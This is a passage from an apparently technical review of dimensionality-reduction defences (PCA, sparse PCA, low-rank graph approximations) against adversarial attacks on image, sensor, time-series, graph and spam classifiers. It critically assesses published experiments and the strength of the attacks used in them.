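Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the same two-layer network and trained 26 versions, keeping between 9 and 784 components. They attacked each version with their ℓ2 attack, using full knowledge of the projection and aiming for a chosen wrong class. The version with 25 components was the hardest to attack, and fooling it took an average change nearly three times as large as fooling the version with all 784. Accuracy was at least 97% for versions with more than 25 components and dropped for those with fewer.

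So far, these results confirm the claim of Bhagoji and colleagues under a strong attack. Carlini and Wagner then compared the defended network with ordinary, undefended convolutional networks. Fooling almost all of these took larger changes to the input than fooling the 25-component network, and they were also more accurate, at about 99.5%. Someone free to choose the architecture would gain more from switching to a convolutional network than from adding PCA to a fully connected one.

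The better classifier in this comparison differs in architecture as well as in having no projection, so Carlini and Wagner ran a second experiment with the architecture fixed. They projected each image onto the leading components, mapped the result back to an image, and trained a convolutional network on these reconstructed images. With 25 or more components, the network's accuracy was 99%. It was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

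This agrees with Bhagoji and colleagues, who found only a marginal gain for their convolutional network and attributed this to lost local detail. Another possible explanation is that convolution already restricts what the first layer can learn. It applies the same small patterns of weights across the whole picture, so the network has less freedom to put large weights on obscure combinations of distant pixels, which is roughly what PCA prevents. Neither team tested this explanation. The result matters most for images, because convolution relies on neighbouring pixels being related, and many other kinds of data, such as tables of measurements, have no such layout.

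### Longer changes rather than immunity

Carlini and Wagner conclude that the defence "is not secure against white-box attacks". In their own paper, Bhagoji and colleagues say they wanted to increase the distance between an ordinary input and the nearest adversarial example, not to make adversarial examples impossible or hard to compute. They therefore do not consider the success of known attacks a limitation of the approach.

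They are right that an attack's success with unlimited changes proves nothing, because every classifier that uses more than one label fails that test, including an adversarially trained one. Their defence also does not depend on hidden gradients, and an independent replication with a strong attack found the increase in distance they had claimed. Many defences from the same period did not survive similar testing. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018 relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

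But the reply doesn't address the convolutional network, which increases the distance more without losing accuracy, or whether the increase is large enough to matter. For the two-layer network, PCA raised the ℓ2 budget at which 90% of images are misclassified from 1.5 to 2.16. Carlini and Wagner judge that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a mean ℓ2 size of about 3.8. On that evidence, most attacks on the defended network would still go unnoticed.

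### PCA against JPEG, filtering and wavelets

Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, compared PCA with other ways of simplifying an image. Unlike in the defence described so far, they fitted PCA to each photograph separately, treating either the rows of pixels or 13 × 13 patches as the data points, and mapped the result back to a picture. They also did not retrain the classifier on simplified images. The test used 1,000 photographs and two published networks, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4.

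Simplifying the images lowered accuracy even when nobody attacked.

| Transformation | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Shrinking small wavelet coefficients towards zero | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Low-resolution wavelet version | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| JPEG compression | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA on rows, 36 components | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| PCA on patches, 13 components | 73.0% | 81.1% |

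In the black-box test, Shaham and colleagues computed attacks on Inception-v3 and used them against Inception-v4. Changes with a norm below 8% of the image's norm did little harm, so the defences had little to repair. Against larger changes, JPEG compression helped with the gradient-sign attacks, while PCA and low-pass filtering did poorly against every attack. In the grey-box test, the attacker knew the network but not the preprocessing. JPEG was usually the best defence or close to it, though PCA on patches worked better against large single-step changes.

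The white-box test includes an attack that projects the gradient onto the kept directions, as in the earlier check on an undefended model. For a fixed projection, this is almost the true gradient of the defended model, but it is computed at the original image instead of the projected one. When PCA is fitted to each image, the kept directions also shift as the attack changes the image, and the attack's gradient leaves out this effect.

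Shaham and colleagues report that JPEG held up well under their white-box attacks. But Athalye and colleagues attacked five image transformations on Inception-v3, including JPEG, and reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest, using perturbations with only 1% of the image's norm. The ranking by Shaham and colleagues therefore applies only to weak or uninformed attackers. We can infer little from it about PCA fitted to a training set with a retrained head, partly because the low clean accuracies in the ranking are due in part to testing the network on images unlike any it had trained on.

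PCA passes on any change that lies in the kept subspace, and a more elaborate projection can fail in the same way. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that replaces each input with the most similar image that a generative network trained on MNIST can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images the network can produce, and a perfect version of this defence would pass these on unchanged. The actual search for the most similar image was imperfect, and their attack on the full defence succeeded only 45% of the time.

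### Adversarial training as a baseline

Adversarial training is the natural defence to compare with, because it has withstood strong attacks better than most. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to do well on the worst change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent to find an approximate worst change for each training image, then trains the network on the altered image with its correct label. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Four other defences tested on the same data at the same budget kept between 0% and 9%. The 47% figure dates from 2018, so a new comparison should use the strongest current model for the chosen dataset and budget.

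Adversarial training is slow because it requires computing an attack for every training image, and training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other norms. It may also suit some classifiers better than others. Bhagoji and colleagues found that it barely helped a linear support vector machine. This is surprising, because training a linear classifier against worst-case changes amounts to penalising the dual norm of its weights, which should help. They added adversarial examples to the training set only occasionally, which may have been too weak a version of the method.

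PCA and adversarial training can be compared directly only on the same data, with the same norm and perturbation budget. The PCA results above come from MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner warn against drawing general conclusions from that dataset. Several defences they tested forced attackers to use clearly larger perturbations on MNIST but had much less effect on CIFAR-10.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest combining dimensionality reduction with adversarial training. Such combinations have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image as a low-rank matrix, which is similar to applying PCA to a single image. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40%. They suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find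 the worst perturbations through the random preprocessing.

The same study suggests a further test for any defence that maps its input back to an image. Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone. Although it had never trained on adversarial examples, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Some of the robustness had therefore come from training on rebuilt images rather than from rebuilding them at test time. With PCA, a tester could train a network on projected images and then attack it with and without the projection.

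PCA might combine better with adversarial training because its projection is fixed, so it adds no randomness to the attack used in training. The experiments with a PCA layer in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, described earlier, suggest otherwise, but they used only one attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and an unusual architecture. A more informative experiment would adversarially train an ordinary network with and without the projection, then run the full sequence of attacks on both versions.

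## Judging the claim that sparse projections are more robust than PCA

Steunou and colleagues claim that sparse PCA makes neural-network classifiers considerably more robust than ordinary PCA does. Their theory cannot establish this, because it compares only upper bounds on sensitivity. The claim therefore rests on their experiments, which use each projection to preprocess the inputs to the same kind of small network and attack both versions.

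### The experiments and their results

One task is MNIST, with the standard 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The other is telling airplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels, with 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Steunou and colleagues kept between 100 and 200 components. On MNIST, about 5% of each sparse component's weights were nonzero. For every projection, they trained a new head with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, for 20 passes through the training set. They report nearly identical clean accuracy for the two methods.

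They used four attacks, with budgets $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.20 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | white-box | 1 | $\varepsilon$ |
| Projected gradient descent | white-box | 40 | $\varepsilon/4$ |
| Momentum iterative method | white-box | 20 | $\varepsilon/5$ |
| Square Attack | class scores only | 5,000 queries | varies |

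The momentum method keeps a running total of the gradients across steps and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

Sparse PCA did better than PCA throughout. Under the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was still about 70% with sparse PCA but close to chance with PCA. Steunou and colleagues describe the gap as even wider under the two multi-step attacks, though they show those results only in plots, without giving numbers. The airplane–frog task showed the same pattern at lower accuracies.

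The gap was smaller elsewhere. On MNIST under ℓ2 budgets, the two methods performed about equally when the budget was small, and the gap widened slowly as the budget grew. Under Square Attack on airplanes and frogs, sparse PCA had only a slight advantage.

Sampling error is at most half a percentage point with MNIST's 10,000 test images, too small to explain the large gaps there. It is about one point with the second task's 2,000 images, so a slight advantage on that task is less certain. Steunou and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs, but the ordering was the same at every number of components, which makes a fluke unlikely.

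On MNIST, sparse PCA has about the same accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2 as PCA has at 0.1 or a little above, so the gain in budget is roughly twofold. The operator norm could contribute at most a factor of 2.8 with 100 components, or 2.0 with 200, and only if each component were a different single pixel. Each component here uses about 39 pixels, so most of the gain probably has some other cause.

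Steunou and colleagues also observe that the ℓ∞ attacks look like high-frequency noise, and suggest that sparse PCA is more robust because it discards the "corresponding high-variance directions". This seems backwards, since high-frequency patterns usually have low variance in images. Ordinary PCA also discards low-variance directions. If anything, a component confined to a few dozen pixels tends to have sharp edges and therefore to pass on more high-frequency noise.

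### Earlier uses of sparse PCA

Steunou and colleagues present their paper as the first empirical study of sparse PCA as a defence. This claim needs qualifying, because Awasthi and colleagues had already used sparse PCA in 2020 to find projections for certified ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Steunou and colleagues cite a different 2020 paper by two of those researchers, but not the sparse PCA paper.

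The two studies overlap only partly. The earlier certificates bound changes in cosine coefficients, not pixels. The earlier study also compared its method with smoothed networks that had no projection, so it did not test whether sparse components are better than ordinary ones. Steunou and colleagues may well be the first to compare the two directly under attack.

*Enhances the Robustness of Deep Learning Models Using Robust Sparse PCA* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2023) is a weaker precedent. It proposes cleaning adversarial images with sparse PCA, but its experiments added only random noise to 1,500 CIFAR-10 images of cars, horses and airplanes. Networks tolerate random noise far better than an attack of the same size, so the results provide no evidence about how well the method defends against attacks.

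### Missing baselines

Every classifier in the comparison has a projection, so the experiments cannot show how much either projection improves on having none. Other researchers have included this baseline. Marzi and colleagues, for example, reported their classifier's accuracy with and without the sparsifying front end.

Bhagoji and colleagues provide a rough baseline without PCA. Under the same single-step attack, PCA raised the perturbation budget needed for a 90% error rate on their two-layer network from 0.11 to 0.23. The PCA classifier of Steunou and colleagues had an error rate close to 90% at 0.2, which suggests that PCA was already making it more robust. But the network in Bhagoji and colleagues' test was narrower and had sigmoid units, so this result can't replace training the 256- and 128-unit head on raw pixels.

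Comparison with a convolutional network matters more for anyone choosing a defence, because Carlini and Wagner found that ordinary convolutional networks resisted attack better than a fully connected network with PCA. Under the single-step attack at 0.2, the convolutional network with a wavelet front end kept 85% accuracy on MNIST, compared with about 70% for sparse PCA. Steunou and colleagues also did not test an adversarially trained network, and they mention combining sparse projections with adversarial training only as future work.

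### The ℓ2 tests

The study uses the same numbers for its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, which makes the ℓ2 attacks on MNIST very weak. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.20 allows a change of Euclidean length up to 5.6, which is 28 times the largest ℓ2 budget. Spread evenly over the whole image, an ℓ2 change of 0.20 shifts each pixel by 0.007, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner needed ℓ2 changes averaging about ten times that size to fool an undefended convolutional network.

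Steunou and colleagues observe that accuracy declines more gradually under ℓ2 attacks. The small budgets are enough to explain this, and may also explain why the methods differed so little on MNIST, since the attacks were weak for both. Much smaller changes can fool classifiers of small photographs, where the methods differed more clearly. Even for CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues trained their networks against ℓ2 changes of 0.25 to 1.0, all beyond the range that Steunou and colleagues tested. An informative MNIST curve would extend to an ℓ2 budget of at least 3.

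The ℓ2 attack also needs checking. The paper gives only one update rule for projected gradient descent, which uses the sign of the gradient. That rule is right for an ℓ∞ budget, but the usual rule for an ℓ2 budget follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

Suppose the code used the sign rule for both. On MNIST, a step that moves all 784 pixels by $\varepsilon/4$ has length $7\varepsilon$. Pulling it back to length $\varepsilon$ nearly erases the previous steps and leaves a change that points almost entirely along the latest sign pattern. For a gradient $g$ with $m$ non-zero entries, such a change achieves only a share

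$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt m\,\|g\|_2}$$

of the effect of following the gradient. The share is 1 if all the non-zero entries are equally large, and 58% if a tenth of them are ten times as large as the others. The attack would therefore be weakest against classifiers whose sensitivity is concentrated in a few pixels, and sparse PCA may well produce such classifiers. Steunou and colleagues have released their code, so a reader can check which rule it uses.

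### Matching the two projections

Steunou and colleagues compare PCA and sparse PCA at the same number of components. PCA keeps at least as much variance as any other projection of the same rank, so this comparison favours sparse PCA if keeping less variance makes a classifier more robust. For example, if 100 sparse components kept 80% of the variance on MNIST, the right comparison might be with the 50 or so PCA components that keep as much.

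Nearly identical clean accuracy does not rule this out, because a classifier can lose much of the variance in its input, and some vulnerable directions with it, before its clean accuracy drops noticeably. Bhagoji and colleagues found that a fully connected network was just as accurate with 60 components as with 331.

The range of 100 to 200 components also leaves out settings that suit PCA better. Carlini and Wagner, for example, found their fully connected network hardest to attack with 25 components. A fairer test would train both methods across a range of 20 to 200 components and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. Sparse PCA would have a real advantage if its curve lay above PCA's, even where the two methods used different numbers of components to reach the same clean accuracy.

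Matching the methods on variance instead requires measuring the variance that the overlapping sparse components keep together. This is $\mathrm{trace}(Q\Sigma Q^\top)$, where the rows of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis of the components' span.

A more revealing experiment uses the same matrix $Q$ but trains a new head on $Qx$ instead of on the sparse features. The head receives the same information and the projection keeps the same subspace, but its rows are now generally dense. If the classifier stays as robust as before, the choice of subspace explains the advantage. If it becomes less robust, the sparse features must have influenced what the head learned.

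### Fewer pixels

Sparse components may protect a classifier by ignoring many pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, but changing an ignored pixel has no effect. If a gradient of fixed Euclidean length is spread evenly over $m$ pixels, the effect of the attack is proportional to $\sqrt m$. A twofold gain in robustness would therefore require sparse PCA to use a quarter as many pixels as PCA, or about 180 of the 719 MNIST pixels that are not always black. A set of 100 components could use so few if they kept reusing the same pixels, but they could just as easily cover the whole digit.

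The classifier uses only the pixels with a non-zero weight in at least one component, and these can be counted. If there are few of them, the control is to delete all the other pixels and fit ordinary PCA to the rest. If this version is as robust as sparse PCA, the gain comes from discarding pixels, and sparsity within each component adds nothing.

Another control is thresholding, which Vävinggren and colleagues describe as taking the ordinary principal components and setting every weight below some cut-off to zero. They note that earlier researchers disagreed about its reliability as a way of finding sparse components, but it is suitable as a control here. With the cut-off set to leave 5% of the weights and each row rescaled to length 1, thresholded PCA has as many non-zero weights as sparse PCA. If it is also as robust, having few non-zero weights is enough to produce the advantage, but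 if it is much less robust, the advantage depends on which weights sparse PCA selects.

The $K/D$ reduction that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report for sparsifying front ends does not show whether sparse PCA is more robust than PCA. In their work, sparsity means that each input has few nonzero coefficients, whereas in sparse PCA each component has few nonzero pixels. Sparse PCA and PCA also keep the same number of features in this comparison, so $K/D$ is the same for both.

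### Different feature scales

The two projections may also produce features of different scales. Features from sparse components of length 1 usually vary less than those from the leading principal components, because a sparse component cannot add up the shared variation of hundreds of pixels. The heads start with the same kind of random weights and train for the same 20 passes, so a head with smaller inputs is initially less sensitive to changes in the image. Training can increase its sensitivity, but may stop before it matches that of the PCA head. Sparse PCA would then be more robust because its output changes less when the image changes, which is also how a penalty on large weights can make a network more robust.

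Multiplying all the sparse features by a single constant, chosen so that their total variance equals that of the PCA features, removes the difference in scale. The head must then be retrained. A useful second experiment is to shrink the PCA features by the same factor and retrain their head. If robustness follows scale in both experiments, sparsity is not the cause. The constant should be the same for every feature, because equalising the features' individual variances would be whitening and would make the head rely more on low-variance directions.

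#### What the software computes

The scale also depends on how the software turns an image into features. A common implementation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.SparsePCA*, does not multiply the image by the sparse components. Because these are not orthogonal, it looks for the features $z$ that best rebuild the image, with a small penalty on large values. If the rows of $S$ are the sparse components and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty, the result for a centred image $x$ is

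$$z = (SS^\top+\rho I)^{-1}Sx.$$

The matrix that plays the role of $W$ is therefore $(SS^\top+\rho I)^{-1}S$, which can be dense even when $S$ is sparse. Take three components $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ of length 1. Suppose $s_2$ has an inner product of 0.5 with each of the others, while $s_1$ and $s_3$ share no pixels. Ignoring the penalty, the first row of the combined matrix is

$$1.5\,s_1 - s_2 + 0.5\,s_3.$$

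The first feature now depends on the pixels of all three components, and its row has length 1.22 instead of 1. With 100 components of 39 pixels each, overlaps could link nearly every component to every other.

Awasthi and colleagues used this library only to find a subspace, from which they built an orthogonal projection, so the dense inverse did not affect their method. It would seriously affect the argument of Steunou and colleagues, which concerns zeros in $W$. If their code uses the library's transform, the 5% describes $S$, and the classifier's first layer may not be sparse.

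A mismatch between the classifier and the attack would be worse. If the head trained on the library's features but the attack computed gradients as if the projection were $S$, the attack would perturb images in the wrong direction. This error would affect only sparse PCA. To rule it out, one can pass some test images through both versions of the projection and check that the features agree to within rounding.

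### Harder optimisation for the attacker

Gradient attacks may have more trouble finding adversarial examples with sparse PCA than with PCA, even when the gradients are correct. The reported gap was widest under multi-step gradient attacks and small under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Sparse PCA would produce this pattern if it made gradients less useful without making the classifier much harder to fool. But the small gap could also mean that Square Attack, with 5,000 random queries, was too weak to do much damage to either classifier.

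Results on MNIST could help distinguish these possibilities. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that Square Attack was stronger than 500 steps of projected gradient descent against most defences tested on MNIST, but weaker on CIFAR-10. Steunou and colleagues plot Square Attack for both tasks but discuss only airplanes and frogs, where it is less likely to expose a failed gradient attack. The MNIST curves for the two attacks should be compared at each budget. If sparse PCA is less accurate under Square Attack, the gradient attack has failed.

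Two other comparisons need no new attack methods. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) checks that multi-step attacks do more damage than single-step ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that reasonable single-step attacks should give similar accuracies, which could be tested by comparing, for example, a step away from the right class with a step towards a wrong one. The attack budgets should also go up to 0.5. They currently stop at 0.20, where sparse PCA is still about 70% accurate under the single-step attack.

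Feature scale can weaken the attack if it affects the size of the class scores, because very large score differences shrink the gradient of the usual loss. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes a logit-scaling attack whose result depends less on the size of the scores. Running it on both classifiers, along with several hundred gradient steps, random restarts and a loss based on score differences, would show whether the robustness gap shrinks as the attacks improve.

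A linear head avoids the problem of weak attacks, because its certified radius is exact and requires no search. One would train linear heads on PCA, sparse PCA, thresholded PCA and the orthonormal basis $Q$, with matched feature scales, and plot their certified accuracy. This takes a few matrix multiplications per projection. Steunou and colleagues recommend such plots but include none. If sparse PCA keeps its advantage, weak attacks cannot explain it for linear classifiers. If the advantage appears only with the network head, weak attacks become the leading explanation, although a network might also make better use of sparse features than a linear classifier.

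## Sensor readings, time series, graphs and anomaly detection

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, where PCA has to compete with convolutional networks. Many other kinds of data lack that alternative, and attacks on them also differ from the small changes made to every pixel of an image. For example, spammers rewrite words, and fake accounts add links to a social network.

### Activity recognition from a smartphone

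Bhagoji and colleagues also tested their defence on 561 features computed from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope. The task is to tell which of six activities, such as sitting or walking upstairs, the phone's owner was doing. The training data come from 21 people and the test data from nine others. Bhagoji and colleagues projected the features onto 70 principal components, trained a linear support vector machine on the projected data and ran the exact white-box attack against it.

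At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 48.3% of correctly classified inputs with PCA and 77.3% without it. PCA lowered clean accuracy from 96.67% to 94.37%. These figures give a robust accuracy of 48.8% with PCA and 21.9% without it.

This gain is real but much smaller than the one on handwritten digits. The budget needed for a 60% error rate rose by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 6 for the same kind of classifier on MNIST. For a 90% error rate it rose from 0.65 to 0.93, a factor of 1.4, though Bhagoji and colleagues call the increase twofold. A fixed classifier equally sensitive in all directions would have gained a factor of $\sqrt{561/70} = 2.8$, so this one probably did not depend especially heavily on the discarded directions. Those directions also seem to have held more useful information than the ones discarded on MNIST, where keeping 80 components reduced accuracy by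 only 0.9 points.

The ℓ2 budget probably gives the attacker too much freedom. Software computes all 561 features from the same few recordings, so someone who tampers with the phone's sensors cannot set each feature independently. Such an attacker would do less damage than the attacks measured here, with or without PCA, and the experiment does not show how much PCA would help against them.

### Time series

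Dimensionality reduction can combine the sensors in a time series at each moment or compress the sequence over time. Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, tried both on recordings of one person's body motion and vital signs, with 22 features at each of 160,860 moments. They used a recurrent neural network to recognise 12 activities and attacked it with an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, using full knowledge of the network.

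| Transformation | Features used | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ budget for 30% attack success | Attack success at budget 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 97.93% | 0.51 | 41% |
| PCA | 18 | 98.80% | 0.76 | 59% |
| PCA | 11 | 96.71% | 0.40 | 31% |
| PCA | 6 | 95.00% | 0.34 | 66% |
| Features a random forest ranks as important | 9 | 96.11% | 0.13 | 54% |
| Features with the most variance | 11 | 91.32% | 0.15 | 68% |
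| Moving average over time | 22 | 96.48% | 0.51 | 44% |
| Candlestick summary of each time window | 22 | 92.78% | 0.11 | 66% |

The last column is a reconstruction, because Alemany and Pissinou report only percentage changes relative to the untransformed network. These changes are all whole multiples of 1/41, which implies that the attack succeeded 41% of the time on that network.

The two measures of robustness give conflicting results for PCA. At a budget of 0.80, 11 components did best and 18 did worse than no PCA. Yet attacks seem to need the largest budget to reach 30% success against the 18-component network. Both results can be true only if attack success on that network jumped from 30% to 59% between budgets of 0.76 and 0.80. More likely, the entries for 11 and 18 components are swapped in the paper's table. This would also fit the paper's text, which describes 11 components as the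 best setting and the other two as worse at nearly all budgets.

Alemany and Pissinou explain the results by codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number that the data occupy. They estimate that the data occupy between 9 and 11 dimensions. On this account, 18 components leave an attacker many directions that point away from the data, while 6 components lose information that the classifier needs. But codimension alone cannot explain why the untransformed network, which has 22 inputs and therefore the largest codimension, was more robust than the 18-component one at 0.80. Differences between training runs might explain it, since each projection requires a newly trained network.

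The evidence against selecting individual features is more consistent. Both selection methods made the network easier to attack on both measures, and the network did far worse with 11 selected features than with 11 principal components. Summarising the sequence over time did not help either. The moving average had little effect, and the candlestick method, which reduces a window of readings to four numbers, made the results much worse.

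These results come from one person's data, one network design and one attack. Even at the largest budget in the table, the attack failed on 59% of inputs to the untransformed network. The paper describes the transformations as a step before training but doesn't specify whether the budget limited changes to the sensor readings or to the transformed features. An ℓ∞ limit on the transformed features would understate what an attacker can do, as it would with images.

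*Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022) points out that distance is a poor measure of similarity for many time series. Suppose a recording is flat except for a single spike of height 1. Moving the spike one step later hardly changes what the recording means, but the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.4. A defence tested only against perturbations that are small by these measures may still fail when someone shifts a signal slightly in time. The paper proposes aligning two series before measuring their similarity, though comparing all possible alignments takes time proportional to the square of their length.

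### Low-rank approximations of graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. A graph neural network classifies each node using that node's features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker can change a node's predicted class by adding or deleting edges around it.

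In 2020, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, proposed a counterpart to the PCA defence. They compute the singular value decomposition $A = U\Sigma V^\top$, keep the ten largest singular values and their vectors, and give the network the rebuilt matrix

$$A_{10} = U_{10}\Sigma_{10}V_{10}^\top.$$

They do the same with the matrix of node features. The idea came from observing that Nettack, an attack that changes a few edges and features to make a model misclassify a chosen node, mainly affected the small singular values.

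To explain why this works, they calculate that $n$ changed edges at one node form a matrix whose largest singular value is $\sqrt n$. If the graph's tenth singular value is larger, they argue, the approximation removes the attack. This holds only if the attack avoids the directions that the approximation keeps. For example, if the graph has a singular value of 10 along one of those directions and an attacker adds a change of size 1 along the same direction, the approximation keeps the whole change.

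Entezari and colleagues tested this weakness themselves with their second attack, LowBlow, which replaces the leading singular values and vectors of Nettack's changes with those of the original graph. The table gives the share of 40 chosen nodes that a graph convolutional network classified correctly after retraining on the attacked graph, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Attack | Defence | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PoliticalBlogs |
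|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| None | rank 10 | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| Nettack | none | 2% | 1% | 6–9% |
| Nettack | rank 10 | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| LowBlow | none | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| LowBlow | rank 10 | 31% | 35% | 38% |

They answer that LowBlow is noticeable, because it changes how many edges the best-connected nodes have. When they allowed only edges that preserved the distribution of these counts, the attack went back to changing the small singular values, and the defence removed it again. They conclude that unnoticeable attacks on graphs always change the small singular values. This conclusion is too strong, since they modified only one attack, and a search designed to evade the defence might have found other edges.

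#### An attack designed for the defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, carried out such a search. The gradient of a singular value decomposition is unstable, so they replaced the decomposition with an approximation while computing the attack. Let $P$ be the projection onto the leading eigenvectors of the clean graph. Its diagonal entry $P_{jj}$ measures how much of node $j$ lies in the kept subspace, just as $p_i$ did for pixels behind a sparsifying front end. For a change $\delta A$ to the graph, they use

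$$\text{low-rank}(A+\delta A) \approx \text{low-rank}(A) + \delta A\circ M, \qquad M_{ij} = \tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The leading eigenvectors usually have only a few large entries, so the weights $M_{ij}$ direct the attack towards edges that the defence will keep. In practice these often connect to nodes that already have many edges. The final test runs the attacked graph through the real defence, not the approximation.

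On a version of Cora-ML with 5,069 edges, accuracy over the whole test set fell to 24% when the attacker changed 2.5% of the edges before training, and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% after training. Random guessing among the seven classes would get about 14% right. When each network faced the strongest attack against it, the one defended with a low-rank approximation did far worse than the undefended one. A plausible reason is that the approximation makes every prediction depend on a few well-connected nodes. A first working version of the attack took about three days to develop.

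Mujkanovic and colleagues did not require the attack to preserve the distribution of edge counts, so they did not directly refute the claim about unnoticeable attacks. They regard that requirement as arbitrary and cite earlier work in which it hardly weakened other attacks.

They also tried the low-rank approximation of the node features, which is the part of this defence most like PCA on images. In preliminary experiments it gave no considerable gain over an undefended network, even against attacks that ignored it. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, give a theoretical result that may help explain why filtering the graph doesn't stop feature attacks either. For a network without its non-linear steps, they prove that the most damaging change to the features has the form

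$$\Delta X = \sqrt\gamma\; v_1 w_1^\top,$$

where $\gamma$ is the squared budget, $w_1$ depends only on the network's weights and $v_1$ is the leading eigenvector of the normalised adjacency matrix. Any low-rank approximation of that matrix keeps $v_1$, and so leaves this attack at full strength.

#### Later defences and large graphs

The rebuilt matrix has few zeros even when the original has many, which *GARNET* (2022) identifies as an obstacle for large graphs. For a graph with 170,000 nodes, the rebuilt matrix would have 29 billion entries and take up about 116 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Multiplying by the three factors in turn avoids storing the full matrix, but it adds no protection against the attack.

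*RGDM* (2026) reports that a newer defence still helps against an attacker who knows about it. The defence combines a low-rank penalty with artificially generated graph structure and edge selection. But the attacker changed the graph only after these steps had produced it, so the test does not show that the low-rank penalty removes adversarial edges.

Few studies yet test a defence with attacks designed for it. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports over 453,000 experiments on graph attacks and defences, but it excludes attacks designed to bypass a defence's core mechanism, to model a setting where neither side knows the other's method. A low-rank defence could do well in such a benchmark and still fail against an attack designed for it, as badly as the defence above.

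### Spam and malware

An attacker who sends spam or malware has to keep the message or program working. *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes evasion as changing behaviour to look benign while preserving malicious functionality. This constraint rules out many of the changes that an ℓ2 budget allows, but it also gives the attacker a way to exploit features that the classifier ignores.

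*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* reports "severe shortcomings of feature reduction" in such settings, because an attacker can replace a feature the classifier uses with a similar one it ignores. Suppose a spam filter adds 2 to a message's score if it contains "pills" and 2 if it contains "tablets". Replacing one word with the other doesn't change the score. But suppose the designer drops "tablets" from the filter to save space, because "pills" already catches most spam. A spammer can then replace "pills" with "tablets" and lower the score from 2 to 0 while leaving the advertisement intact.

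This is consistent with the earlier result that projecting never makes a fixed classifier easier to attack at a projected input under an ℓ2 budget, because that result assumes the attacker is limited only by distance. Under that limit alone, the spammer could have deleted "pills" from the start, which is a shorter change than replacing it and works just as well on the full filter. But a spammer selling pills has to mention them somehow. Dropping a feature lets the spammer put that information where the classifier no longer sees it, though it adds no new way to influence the score.

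PCA avoids the problem if it combines interchangeable words into one feature, but it may instead keep the difference between their counts. Suppose half of all messages are spam, each spam message contains exactly one of two interchangeable words with equal probability, and other messages contain neither. The sum of the two word counts identifies spam perfectly and stays the same when one word replaces the other. Such a replacement affects the difference between the counts most. Along unit vectors, the difference has a variance of 0.25 and the sum only 0.125, so PCA with one component keeps the difference and discards the sum.

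Feature reduction need not weaken a spam filter if the method accounts for evasion. The 2015 selection method described earlier does this by measuring what an attacker can do with the remaining features.

### Novelty detection

A one-class novelty detector learns what normal examples look like and flags anything else. Many use an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The network is trained only on normal examples, so it should rebuild normal inputs well and others badly, and the reconstruction error serves as a novelty score.

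Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) argue in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* that novelty detection tolerates much heavier reduction than classification. A classifier for ten digits must keep whatever distinguishes a 3 from an 8, but a detector trained on 8s needs only enough information to rebuild an 8, and it works better if it cannot rebuild a 3.

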